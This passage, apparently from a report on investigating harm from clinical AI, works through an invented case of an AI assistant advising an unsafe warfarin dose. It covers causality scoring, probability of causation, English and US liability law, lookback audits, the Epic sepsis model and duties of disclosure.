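| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Good, if logs survive |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | None: switching software off doesn't undo an injury |
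| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | None for the injury: a replay tests only the output |
| Could something else have caused the event on its own? | −1 | +2 | Good, but needs an answer for each link |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | None for the injury |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | None |
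| Has the patient reacted like this to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | None: errors in other patients matter more |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Good |

The four usable questions are worth at most 6 points, so an AI output could never score higher than "probable". The warfarin advice would score 2 points, making it a "possible" cause. It would get 2 points for timing and 1 for the laboratory results, but lose 1 because the infection and the antibiotic might have caused the bleeding on their own.

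The World Health Organization and Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) method uses six categories instead of points: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional and unassessable. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* explains the main ones. A "possible" cause fits the timing, but something else could also explain the event. For "probable", reviewers must also have ruled out disease and other treatments, and the patient must have responded reasonably to stopping the treatment, where that applies. "Certain" also requires a clear clinical pattern and, if the treatment was repeated, supporting evidence from that. The warfarin advice is again only "possible", since nobody can rule out the antibiotic as the cause.

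In 2021, Embi proposed the term algorithmovigilance for applying drug-safety methods to software. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, suggest replacing the repeat dose with reproducibility tests to find the conditions under which an error recurs. They also suggest ablation studies, which isolate each component, from the scanner to the user's interpretation, to find the one responsible. Both methods are useful, but mostly for explaining the error, not for deciding whether it hurt the patient. Balendran and colleagues also point out that the mechanism of some widely prescribed drugs is unknown or poorly understood. Reviewers still grade how likely it is that those drugs caused harm, so investigators don't need a faithful explanation of a model's output before they can decide whether it did harm.

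Balendran and colleagues offer no scoring scale, and none designed for AI events appears to be in general use. Recent work such as *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* instead covers using AI to grade reactions to drugs. Vaccines provide a precedent for a separate scale, since they have their own WHO method. *A Two-Year Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes that method as sorting events into consistent, inconsistent and indeterminate. A scale for AI would need to grade the effect on the decision and the effect on the patient separately, because a single score could hide the fact that one of the causal links is weak.

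### The probability of causation

A civil court needs to know whether causation is more likely than not, and "possible" doesn't answer that. Statisticians estimate the probability from two risks. If p₁ is the risk of an outcome with an exposure and p₀ is the risk without it, then

Probability of causation = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If 4 in 100 patients bleed on a higher dose and 1 in 100 on a lower one, the higher dose accounts for three of the four bleeds. So if a patient on the higher dose bled, there is a 75% chance that the higher dose caused the bleed.

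Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the formula is exact only under two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same risk if treated alike. The second is no prevention, meaning the exposure never protects anyone from the outcome. If the exposure does protect some people, the formula gives only a lower bound, and the upper bound is the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀)/p₁.

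Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, show that knowing how often an outcome occurs with and without a treatment may not settle whether the treatment caused it in a particular person. Suppose a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, and Ann took it and is healthy. The medicine may have helped a third of the children and harmed none. Half of the healthy children would then have been healthy anyway, so the chance that it helped Ann is 50%. Or it may have cured every sick child and made every healthy one ill, in which case it certainly helped her. The shares of healthy children with and without the medicine are the same in both cases.

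Confounding can make the formula badly wrong. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug that raised deaths in a trial from 14 to 16 per 1,000, for which the formula gives a probability of causation of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients chose the drug and two died, while 1,000 declined it and 28 died. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who declined it account for that whole number, so the two users who died would both have lived without the drug, and the true probability of causation is 100%. Doctors also choose when to consult an AI assistant, so figures from a trial may not apply to the doctors who use one on a ward.

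### The figures for the warfarin case

In an invented example, 80% of comparable doctors raise the dose when they see the advice and 30% do so without it, perhaps because they also read the old plan in the notes. The risk of bleeding is 4% at the raised dose and 1% otherwise.

| Link | With | Without | Probability of causation | Range if prevention is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to raised dose | 80% | 30% | 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
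| Raised dose to bleeding | 4% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Whole chain | | | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.875 |

Dawid and colleagues prove that the probability for a chain is the product of the probabilities for its links if the links are independent and the cause works only through the steps in the chain. Here, the product is 0.625 × 0.75, or about 0.47, which is below the civil threshold of one half even though each link is above it.

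More warfarin hardly ever prevents bleeding, so 0.75 is reasonable for the link from dose to injury. Advice can sometimes prevent a dose increase, since a doctor about to raise the dose might see the recommendation, have doubts and check the chart. If we allow for that, the chain's range is 0.47 to 0.66, which spans the threshold.

The independence of the two links is also doubtful. A doctor who depends on the assistant may be slower to order another INR, which would make a raised dose more dangerous. If we know only that the links have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.75, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.625.

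The stale result may also have contributed to the bleeding by making bad advice look sensible. A working interface probably wouldn't have changed the recommendation, but the screen would have shown an INR of 2.7 beside it, and a doctor could have rejected the advice much more easily. A hospital could test this by showing both versions of the screen to other doctors.

Evidence about the steps between the advice and the harm can change these probabilities. If investigators don't know what the doctor did, they use the overall bleeding risk, which the advice raises from 1.9% to 3.4%, giving a probability of 0.44. If they know that the doctor raised the dose, the probability rises to 0.47. Dawid and colleagues find that such gains are often small, even when investigators confirm many steps, but that a single negative finding can be decisive. If investigators found in the audit log that the doctor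 had ordered 5 mg before opening the advice, the advice could not have caused that order, and the probability would fall to zero.

### When the links pass and the chain fails

A court could decide the warfarin case either way on these figures. English courts treat a past event as certain once they find it more likely than not. A judge might first find that the advice probably changed the dose, take that as settled, and then find that the dose probably caused the bleeding, in which case the patient would win. If the judge asked only whether the patient would have avoided the bleeding without the advice, the judge would put the probability at 0.47, and the patient would lose.

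Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made it well known in 1977, and scholars still disagree about how to solve it. One objection to multiplying the probabilities is that a long chain can fail even when every link is strong. Ten independent links that are each 93% likely have a combined probability of only 48%.

Some scholars think courts should instead compare the rival accounts and accept the most plausible one. The warfarin patient would do better under that approach. Her account has a probability of 0.47. The probability that the doctor would have raised the dose anyway is 0.375, and the probability that the advice changed the dose but she would have bled regardless is 0.16. Her account is the most likely of the three, although the other two combined are more likely than not.

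Multiplying seems right for this question because both links belong to a single legal issue, whether the injury would have happened without the advice. If a court tested each link separately, a claimant could strengthen a weak case just by dividing it into more steps. Tian and Pearl caution that their measure is too crude for events with several stages unless it accounts for the process in between, so a court shouldn't treat 0.47 as precise.

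### Where the baseline figures come from

The result is very sensitive to the baseline. If 26% of doctors, instead of 30%, would have raised the dose without the advice, the chain's probability would be 0.51 and the patient would pass the threshold.

A hospital could estimate how the doctors would behave by giving comparable doctors the same case with and without the advice, or by looking at doses from before it introduced the assistant. But doctors who volunteer for a test may be unusually careful, and other things may have changed since the older doses were recorded. Investigators could estimate the bleeding risk from clinical trials, registries of patients on warfarin or the hospital's own records. Doctors mostly raise the warfarin dose when the INR is too low, so records of raised doses would probably understate the danger to a woman whose INR was 2.7.

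The figures should come from patients like her. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that information about patients' characteristics can narrow the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using incomplete knowledge of how the causes connect. But a hospital may have very few patients in their seventies who take warfarin and clarithromycin and have pneumonia. With 100 patients at each dose, four bleeds at one dose and one at the other would give 95% intervals for the bleeding risk of 1.6% to 9.8% and 0.2% to 5.4%. The intervals overlap, so the data would be compatible with no effect.

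Courts can be wary of such figures even when they are better. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted causation when an exposure more than doubles the risk, meaning the probability of causation is above one half. But Solicitors Journal's *LXLP v St Georges University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* reports that the judge in a recent English birth-injury case called it tenuous to move from population data on risk reduction to a finding about one patient. An expert report in the warfarin case should therefore give the range, explain where each figure came from, and put more weight on evidence about this doctor and this patient, such as the dose the doctor had in mind and any INR from day two or three.

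### The legal tests

English courts start with but-for causation, which is satisfied if the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) keeps this test. It is a non-binding statement by a group of lawyers and academics on how existing law applies to AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects experts to help by reviewing prompts and running different scenarios, much like the replays in the warfarin case. The Taskforce considers the difficulties of proving causation no more severe than in cases without AI.

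The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) is less confident. Its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft, warns that claimants will often have very little evidence that AI caused their injury and may struggle to find a firm willing to take the risk. This concern is well founded, because replays can help only the claimants who can get the records and access to the model.

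The result of the but-for test depends on the breach. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a claimant must show what would probably have happened with reasonable care, which may be hard if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated when used properly. In a claim against the warfarin doctor, the breach would be raising the dose. Only the link from dose to bleeding would matter, and at 0.75 that link passes the test.

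In a claim against the developer, the patient must prove the whole chain, from the output to the dose increase to the injury. The result depends on whether the output is compared with no advice or with sound advice. With no advice, 30% of doctors raise the dose. If a sound assistant had recommended staying at 3 mg, perhaps only 10% would have raised it, and the probability of the whole chain would be 0.66. For the same injury, the patient can therefore win against the doctor and either win or lose against the developer, depending on the comparison.

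Courts sometimes relax the but-for test. Under the doctrine of material contribution, a breach can count as a cause if it contributed more than negligibly to a single harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the doctrine applies when several parties in breach each contributed but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the doctrine couldn't apply to AI.

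Recent decisions keep the doctrine of material contribution narrow. Lawyers Service Newsletter's *Material contribution* (2025) cites *Holmes v Poeton*, in which the Court of Appeal held that the doctrine covers indivisible injuries, whose severity doesn't depend on the amount of the cause. The claimant, who had Parkinson's disease, still lost because its cause was too uncertain. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports that the same court stressed in that case that material contribution is no substitute for the but-for test. In the birth-injury case, the hospital had admitted negligence, but Tughans' *Causation is still key* explains that earlier antibiotics would probably not have changed the outcome and that the judge considered the injury divisible.

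The doctrine might matter for the warfarin patient if the raised dose and the antibiotic both pushed up her INR and nobody could say whether either alone would have caused the bleeding. But if she would not have bled without both, the raised dose already passes the but-for test. Prescribing the antibiotic may have been reasonable, so the case may not fit Mishcon de Reya's description of several parties in breach.

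A rarer exception comes from *Fairchild*, a case about the asbestos cancer mesothelioma. Scientists couldn't identify which exposure had caused the disease, so the House of Lords accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk as enough. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce thinks this exception could extend to AI. A claimant would have a weaker argument for applying it if a replay could have shown whether the output caused the harm, but someone had deleted the records.

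Loss of chance would compensate a patient in proportion to the chance that a breach took away, but English law generally rejects it for medical injuries. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He recovered nothing for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt diagnosis. Some US states, including Massachusetts, do allow such claims. The difference will matter when an image reader misses a tumour that was already hard to cure. For the warfarin patient, damages in proportion to a probability of 0.47 would be 47% of the full amount, but the all-or-nothing rule gives her nothing unless a statutory presumption of causation helps her.

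### When the clinician accepts or overrides the advice

A developer may argue that the doctor's decision was an intervening act, a later event that breaks the chain of causation between a breach and an injury. Such an act usually has to be independent or unreasonable enough to displace the original cause. A doctor who accepts dosing advice is using the assistant as the developer intended, so acceptance alone should rarely break the chain. The argument would be stronger if the doctor had seen the INR of 2.7 and a clear warning about clarithromycin and had raised the dose anyway. Even then, a court could find that both the advice and the doctor's decision caused the injury.

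If the doctor overrides bad advice and chooses a safe dose, the advice caused no injury, although the hospital should still report the near miss. If the doctor overrides good advice and the patient is injured, the investigator has to work out what would have happened if the doctor had followed it. The software may still have contributed if staff had learned to ignore it after many false alarms.

The association of injury lawyers warns that a court might treat a system's own learning as the intervening act, which would leave injured people with no one to sue. That argument would be weak in the warfarin case, because the assistant hadn't learned anything new. It had read an old plan that the hospital's staff had copied and the developer's software had supplied, and the staff and the developer could both have foreseen that an old plan would sometimes be wrong.

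## Audit, disclosure and professional accountability

The warfarin assistant probably took its dose from an old plan that staff had copied into one patient's notes. Staff copy text forward in many records, and the same assistant reads them all, so the hospital has to find out whether other patients received similar advice. It can do this with a lookback audit, a search of past cases for the same error. The hospital also has to tell the injured woman what happened, and a professional regulator may examine what her doctor did.

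### The medical algorithmic audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu and colleagues adapted a procedure for companies' internal audits of AI to healthcare. They expect the developer and the hospital to do the work together, in six stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the tool is for, who uses it and what harm it could do.
2. Mapping: they trace the path from the data to the patient and list how each step could fail.
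3. Collecting artefacts: they gather the developer's test results, the data, the logs and access to the model.
4. Testing: they read through wrong outputs for patterns, compare groups of patients, and give the tool deliberately difficult inputs.
5. Reflection: they decide how to reduce the risks, for example by retraining the model or restricting its use.
6. Post-audit: they record the results and plan the next audit.

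The mapping stage uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. Auditors typically score each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. This can rank a severe fault below a much milder one. For example, a fault that scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection gets 60, while one that scores 4 on all three gets 64. A hospital should therefore review every potentially fatal fault, whatever its product.

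Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the method the same year on a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The model outperformed five radiologists, scoring 0.994 against their average of 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the audit found two problems that this score did not show. The model made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, and its alert threshold no longer gave the expected balance between missed fractures and false alarms on X-rays from another hospital. An international group has since addressed the data needed for such checks in its STANDING Together recommendations (2024). It asks developers to document which groups their datasets include and to test performance in groups at risk of worse results.

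### Searching past outputs for a known fault

Investigators starting a lookback audit already know one fault, so they can go straight to testing. They write that fault as a rule that a computer can apply to every logged request. For the stale INR, the rule compares the INR in each input with the latest result the laboratory had released by the time of the request. For the copied line, the rule finds requests where an old note contains a planned warfarin dose and the assistant recommended the same dose.

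The rule should search the inputs and recommendations, not the assistant's written rationales. In the warfarin case, the rationale cited the INR but not the old plan, so a search for rationales that mention old plans would have missed the case that prompted the audit.

Before relying on the rule, investigators should check that it finds the original case and a few similar ones they have planted. A pharmacist then reviews each flagged request and checks whether the doctor accepted the dose, what the patient's next INR was and whether the patient bled. Patients who are still taking a wrong dose need a call the same day. The search can go back only as far as the logs do. Prescribing records may show unexplained dose increases from before then, but not whether the assistant recommended them.

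### What a clean sample can prove

A search rule finds only the fault it was written to find, so the hospital also needs a random sample to learn how often the assistant gives dangerous advice of any kind.

Suppose the assistant has advised on 12,000 patients, and reviewers check 300 cases at random and find no dangerous advice. If the true rate of dangerous advice were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but that still leaves room for dangerous advice in up to about 120 of the 12,000 cases.

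Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. When n random cases contain no errors,

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

The Wilson interval used for the replays is slightly more conservative and gives an upper limit of 1.3%, or about 150 patients. To bring that limit down to 12 patients, reviewers would have to check between 2,500 and 3,000 cases without finding an error.

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they spot only 80% of errors, the upper limit for 300 apparently clean cases is about 1.25%. The measured error rate can also depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is, as with the AI scribes' notes.

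Combining the two searches makes sense. If the rule flagged 240 of the 12,000 requests, pharmacists could review all 240 and a random 300 of the rest. They should report the results separately, because if 60 of the flagged requests contained dangerous advice, that 25% rate would apply only to requests the rule had flagged.

### Subgroups and the decision to suspend

An overall sample with no errors is weak evidence that small groups are safe. If 45 of the 300 patients were taking an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin and the audit found no errors among them, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 6%. At the same proportion, the full 12,000 would include 1,800 such patients, and about 115 of them could have received dangerous advice. The hospital should draw a separate sample from any group it has reason to worry about.

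Auditors should also choose in advance which groups to compare. In this case, these might include patients with poor kidney function, those on interacting drugs and those on wards served by the faulty interface. If auditors compare 20 groups using the usual 5% significance level, on average one will look different by chance even when the tool works equally well for all of them. An unexpected difference is therefore a reason to draw a fresh sample from that group.

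The hospital has to weigh the harm a tool does against the harm of working without it, so no error rate automatically justifies suspension. The case for immediate suspension is strong when the fault could seriously injure someone, may be continuing and is hard for clinicians to see. The warfarin fault meets all three conditions. The hospital should stop the assistant's warfarin advice without waiting for the audit to finish, and probably its dosing advice for other drugs, since old plans for those drugs could cause the same error. It could keep unrelated functions running. Before restoring the advice, the hospital should rerun the flagged requests on the corrected system and check a new random sample.

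### A fault that only an audit could reveal

The best-known example of such a fault, now historical, is in a sepsis warning model that Epic, a US company that sells electronic health records, supplied to hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The table is derived from their figures.

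| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the hospital stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. It scored 0.63 at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

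An inquiry into any one of the 1,709 missed cases could easily have concluded that sepsis is hard to predict, with no way of knowing that the model missed two cases in three. Doctors often recognised sepsis themselves, so the patients the model missed didn't necessarily go untreated. Of the 843 patients the model detected, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first. But in October 2022, STAT, a health news site, reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The company had also adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that relies on those orders can warn doctors about an infection they are already treating.

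A later study at Michigan, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), showed how much this kind of problem could matter. On records from before the overhaul, the model scored 0.87 over the whole hospital stay but 0.53 when they counted only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Local training may help, but it also means that a hospital can no longer learn much about its own version from another hospital's audit.

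### What the patient must be told

In England, hospitals have a statutory duty of candour when an incident causes moderate harm or worse. As Ibrahim and Hudson explain, the hospital must tell the patient the known facts about what happened and apologise. An apology is not an admission of liability. Doctors and nurses have a similar professional duty.

The statutory duty doesn't mention AI, but a hospital that knows an AI assistant recommended the harmful dose would be leaving out a known fact if it blamed only "a prescribing error". The patient therefore has a good claim under the duty to be told about the AI after an injury, even if nobody had to mention it before.

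Rules on telling patients about AI in advance vary. California requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed professional has reviewed them, and Texas requires practitioners to disclose AI used for diagnosis. In the UK, patients told the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that they want to know when AI is part of their care, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

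Deciding what to disclose is harder when nobody knows why the system gave its advice. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that a meaningful explanation has to cover the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the model is for similar patients. They distinguish ordinary medical uncertainty from opacity that a developer has built into a product. They consider it presumptively wrong to use a system for high-risk care if such opacity will foreseeably prevent clinicians from explaining a harmful decision.

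This argument is stronger as a guide to what hospitals should buy than to what they must disclose. The law requires an honest account of what is known, so a hospital can comply by admitting that it doesn't know the reason. Rerunning the system can also provide some of the missing explanation. In the constructed sepsis case, investigators could rerun the triage system with a higher heart rate, or with the patient's confusion removed, and tell her whether either change affected her rating.

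The greater danger is a false explanation. An early letter to the warfarin patient might repeat the assistant's rationale as fact, although the replays contradict it as an explanation of the 5 mg dose. Until someone has run them, the letter, like the incident report, should present the INR only as the reason the assistant gave. A later letter, invented like the case itself, could read:

> An AI assistant recommended raising your warfarin to 5 mg a day, and your doctor accepted the advice. Your blood result that morning was within the target range, but the assistant had only an older, lower one. We have since rerun the same request many times. The recommended dose probably came from an old plan in your notes, and the older blood result made little difference to it. We can't be sure that you would have avoided the bleed on your usual dose, because your infection and antibiotic also raised the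 risk. We are checking whether this happened to other patients.

Staff may need training to give such an account. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff in one Romanian hospital network. Only 24.8% were familiar with the EU's AI Act, compared with 67.9% for the GDPR. People who knew more about the rules on AI errors felt more confident about disclosing them (correlation 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs). The survey can't show that knowledge produced the confidence, and people who feel confident may not actually tell a patient. Part of the knowledge test covered a proposed EU directive on AI liability that was withdrawn in 2025, so the scores only partly measure knowledge of current law.

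### Legal rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, but only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Most medical software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so it falls outside Article 86. Annex III does list emergency patient triage, so a patient whom a triage system wrongly ranked as low priority may have this right, while the warfarin patient would not.

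The GDPR may offer more. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

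The court was in effect describing a counterfactual test, and the warfarin replays would provide one. Its phrase "actually applied" also appears to require a faithful explanation. A developer that sent the patient only the assistant's fluent rationale would not have shown what the system did with her data.

However, the ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor approved the 5 mg dose. The patient could cite the court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender drew strongly on it. She could argue that a doctor who accepted a dose in 40 seconds drew strongly on the assistant. The hospital would reply that the doctor could read the advice, had the training to judge it and was free to refuse it. I expect this claim would be hard to win, though audit logs showing that doctors accepted nearly everything would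 help her. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the question is whether a human was meaningfully involved, which would lead to much the same dispute.

### How regulators judge the clinician

Ibrahim and Hudson note that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make with digital tools. In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards takes a similar view in its 2024 guidance and expects doctors to be able to justify their decisions, whether they followed an AI tool's advice or rejected it.

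A doctor can be responsible for a bad decision without being guilty of misconduct. A UK tribunal first establishes the facts, then decides whether any failing was serious, and then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired. One mistake made in good faith will often not lead to a finding of impairment, especially if the doctor has understood it and changed how they work. The warfarin doctor's case would be more serious if the logs showed a habit of accepting dangerous advice within seconds. Writing "latest INR checked" in the notes without having opened the results could be worse still, because tribunals treat dishonesty very seriously.

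A doctor who rejects good advice from an AI system faces the same test as one who follows bad advice. Suppose a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert after ten false ones that week. The alert history helps explain the decision, but a tribunal would also want to know whether the doctor examined the patient. In either case, a short note of the doctor's reasons, written at the time, is useful evidence.

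Unlike the technical inquiry, a tribunal needs to know whether a competent doctor could reasonably have relied on what was on the screen. The assistant's rationale was clinically sensible, so it may support the doctor's defence even though it didn't explain the 5 mg. That support would be weaker if the screen also showed the date of the result, or if the doctor knew about the clarithromycin.

The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba shows how hard it can be to separate a doctor's failings from a hospital's. She was a junior doctor in Leicester when a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in 2011. The hospital was short of staff that day, and a computer failure delayed his test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and a tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off instead, but in August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension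 and held that the tribunal could take the hospital's wider failures into account. A missing INR result would be a similar failure in the systems a doctor relies on.

Under an approach called just culture, managers are expected to support staff who made an honest mistake and to punish only reckless or deliberate conduct. The aim is to make this distinction before a case reaches a regulator. NHS England's guide to just culture includes a substitution test, in which managers consider whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in the same situation. Showing other doctors the screen the clinician saw would be a direct way to run that test.

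The substitution test is weak when a whole ward uses the same tool. If everyone has stopped checking its advice, the test clears each of them, although the patients are no safer. Investigators should then look at the people who set the workload and approved the tool.

### Protected inquiries and the patient's evidence

Parliament gave HSSIB, England's healthcare safety investigator, a "safe space" because staff may speak more freely if nobody can use their words against them. With limited exceptions, HSSIB may not disclose the material it holds for an investigation. Its reports are not admissible in civil claims or disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court allows it. A hospital's own investigation has no such general protection.

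In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product", which includes analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to a registered patient safety organisation. The Act does not protect the patient's original medical record. Hospitals and claimants have gone to court over documents that do not clearly belong to either category.

The argument for keeping evidence given to investigators confidential is that frank evidence prevents future injuries. The doctor in the warfarin case might admit to never checking the assistant's INR, or a pharmacist might describe a workaround that the whole ward uses, but neither is likely to do so if a lawyer can read it out later. Developers may also share test results more readily if competitors and claimants can't obtain them.

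Injured patients also have a strong case for disclosure. If replays take place only inside a protected inquiry, a patient may know that investigators found the cause and still be unable to prove it. Secrecy can also damage trust in a hospital that has just promised to be candid.

Separating testimony from machine records would resolve much of the conflict. Doctors may stay silent if they fear the consequences of speaking, but the prospect of disclosure doesn't change what a log records. Hospitals should therefore keep the inputs, outputs and version records outside the protected file, where ordinary disclosure rules apply. They could also commission the replays under a plan agreed with the patient and the developer, and give all sides the raw results. Interviews and the investigators' discussions could remain protected. The developer may still object that the prompts reveal trade secrets,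 but a court can restrict who sees them, much as the EU court proposed for credit scores.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, also helped develop the medical algorithmic audit. The Commission first held an open call for evidence, and the MHRA (2026) summarised the 761 responses. Most groups of respondents wanted significant reform without a complete overhaul, but patients and the public were almost evenly split between significant reform (34%) and an overhaul (35%).

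HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and that 65% wanted more monitoring of products in use. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or found significant gaps in it. People with strong views are more likely to respond, so these percentages don't represent the public as a whole. The MHRA found wide support for sharing liability, but some respondents would place it on the clinician, others on the healthcare provider and others on the manufacturer.

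The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They treat safety as a shared responsibility of manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN lists several that bear on investigations:

- Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments.
- Manufacturers should report more regularly on how their devices perform, including when performance declines.
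- The MHRA should improve its Yellow Card scheme for reporting incidents.
- The Department of Health and Social Care should bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress after substandard care.

Contracts between developers and hospitals could make the most practical difference. In the warfarin case, a good contract would have named the party responsible for checking that laboratory results reached the assistant. It could also have guaranteed the hospital access to the assistant's logs and a replay on the original model version. But patients are not parties to these contracts and may never see them. A contract could also allocate responsibility clearly but badly, if a large developer used its bargaining power to pass risks on to a small hospital.

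Performance reports might have revealed Epic's problem sooner if they had included missed cases as well as the accuracy of the alerts. They would be less likely to reveal the copied warfarin plan, which depended on one hospital's notes, so finding it would still require a local audit.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. Burges Salmon describes plans for a working group on responsibilities that will include the care regulator, the professional regulators and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service. By spring 2027, the MHRA intends to publish a detailed roadmap and consult on which software counts as a medical device. It proposes to consider a product's functions, design and context as well as its stated purpose, which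 would partly address the objection that similar AI scribes face different rules because they are marketed differently.

Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government has promised to keep patients informed about AI in their care and to create a public search tool for incidents involving medical devices. The health department will also work with the Patient Safety Commissioner on access to redress, but this commitment does not yet amount to a compensation scheme. For now, injured patients have to claim under existing law.

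## Who is liable, and how a claim is proved

The woman in the warfarin case could seek compensation from her doctor, the hospital or the assistant's developer. She would need different evidence against each, and only some of these claims would require her to prove why the assistant recommended 5 mg.

### The routes to compensation

A claim against a clinician is usually for negligence, and the use of AI doesn't change the basic test. In England, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of fellow doctors would have done the same, provided their reasoning is logical. If every doctor on the ward accepted the assistant's doses without checking, that would help the warfarin doctor's defence, but a judge could still find the practice indefensible. US states have their own versions of the test, and experts usually tell the jury what competent doctors do.

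Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong, so a patient injured in an English NHS hospital normally sues the hospital trust instead of the doctor. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, so a patient suing the hospital may have to show that it presented the doctor as one of its own staff.

A hospital can also be liable for its own failings. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* separates risks that come from the AI system, from the clinician and from how the hospital deploys the system. It lists negligent implementation and oversight as possible grounds for a claim against the hospital. If nobody had tested the warfarin assistant with a missing laboratory result, the patient could have a claim on those grounds without having to prove that her doctor was careless.

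A claim against the developer is usually for product liability, which is strict, meaning the patient has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The same paper gives defective design and failure to warn as possible grounds for liability. US patients face several obstacles. Courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. Federal law blocks many claims about devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, though most AI devices went through a less demanding one that gives their manufacturers less protection. A manufacturer can also usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, even if the patient never hears of the risk.

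In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether software supplied over the internet counts as goods. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing the law. Until the law changes, a patient may have to sue the developer for negligence and prove what a careful developer would have done differently.

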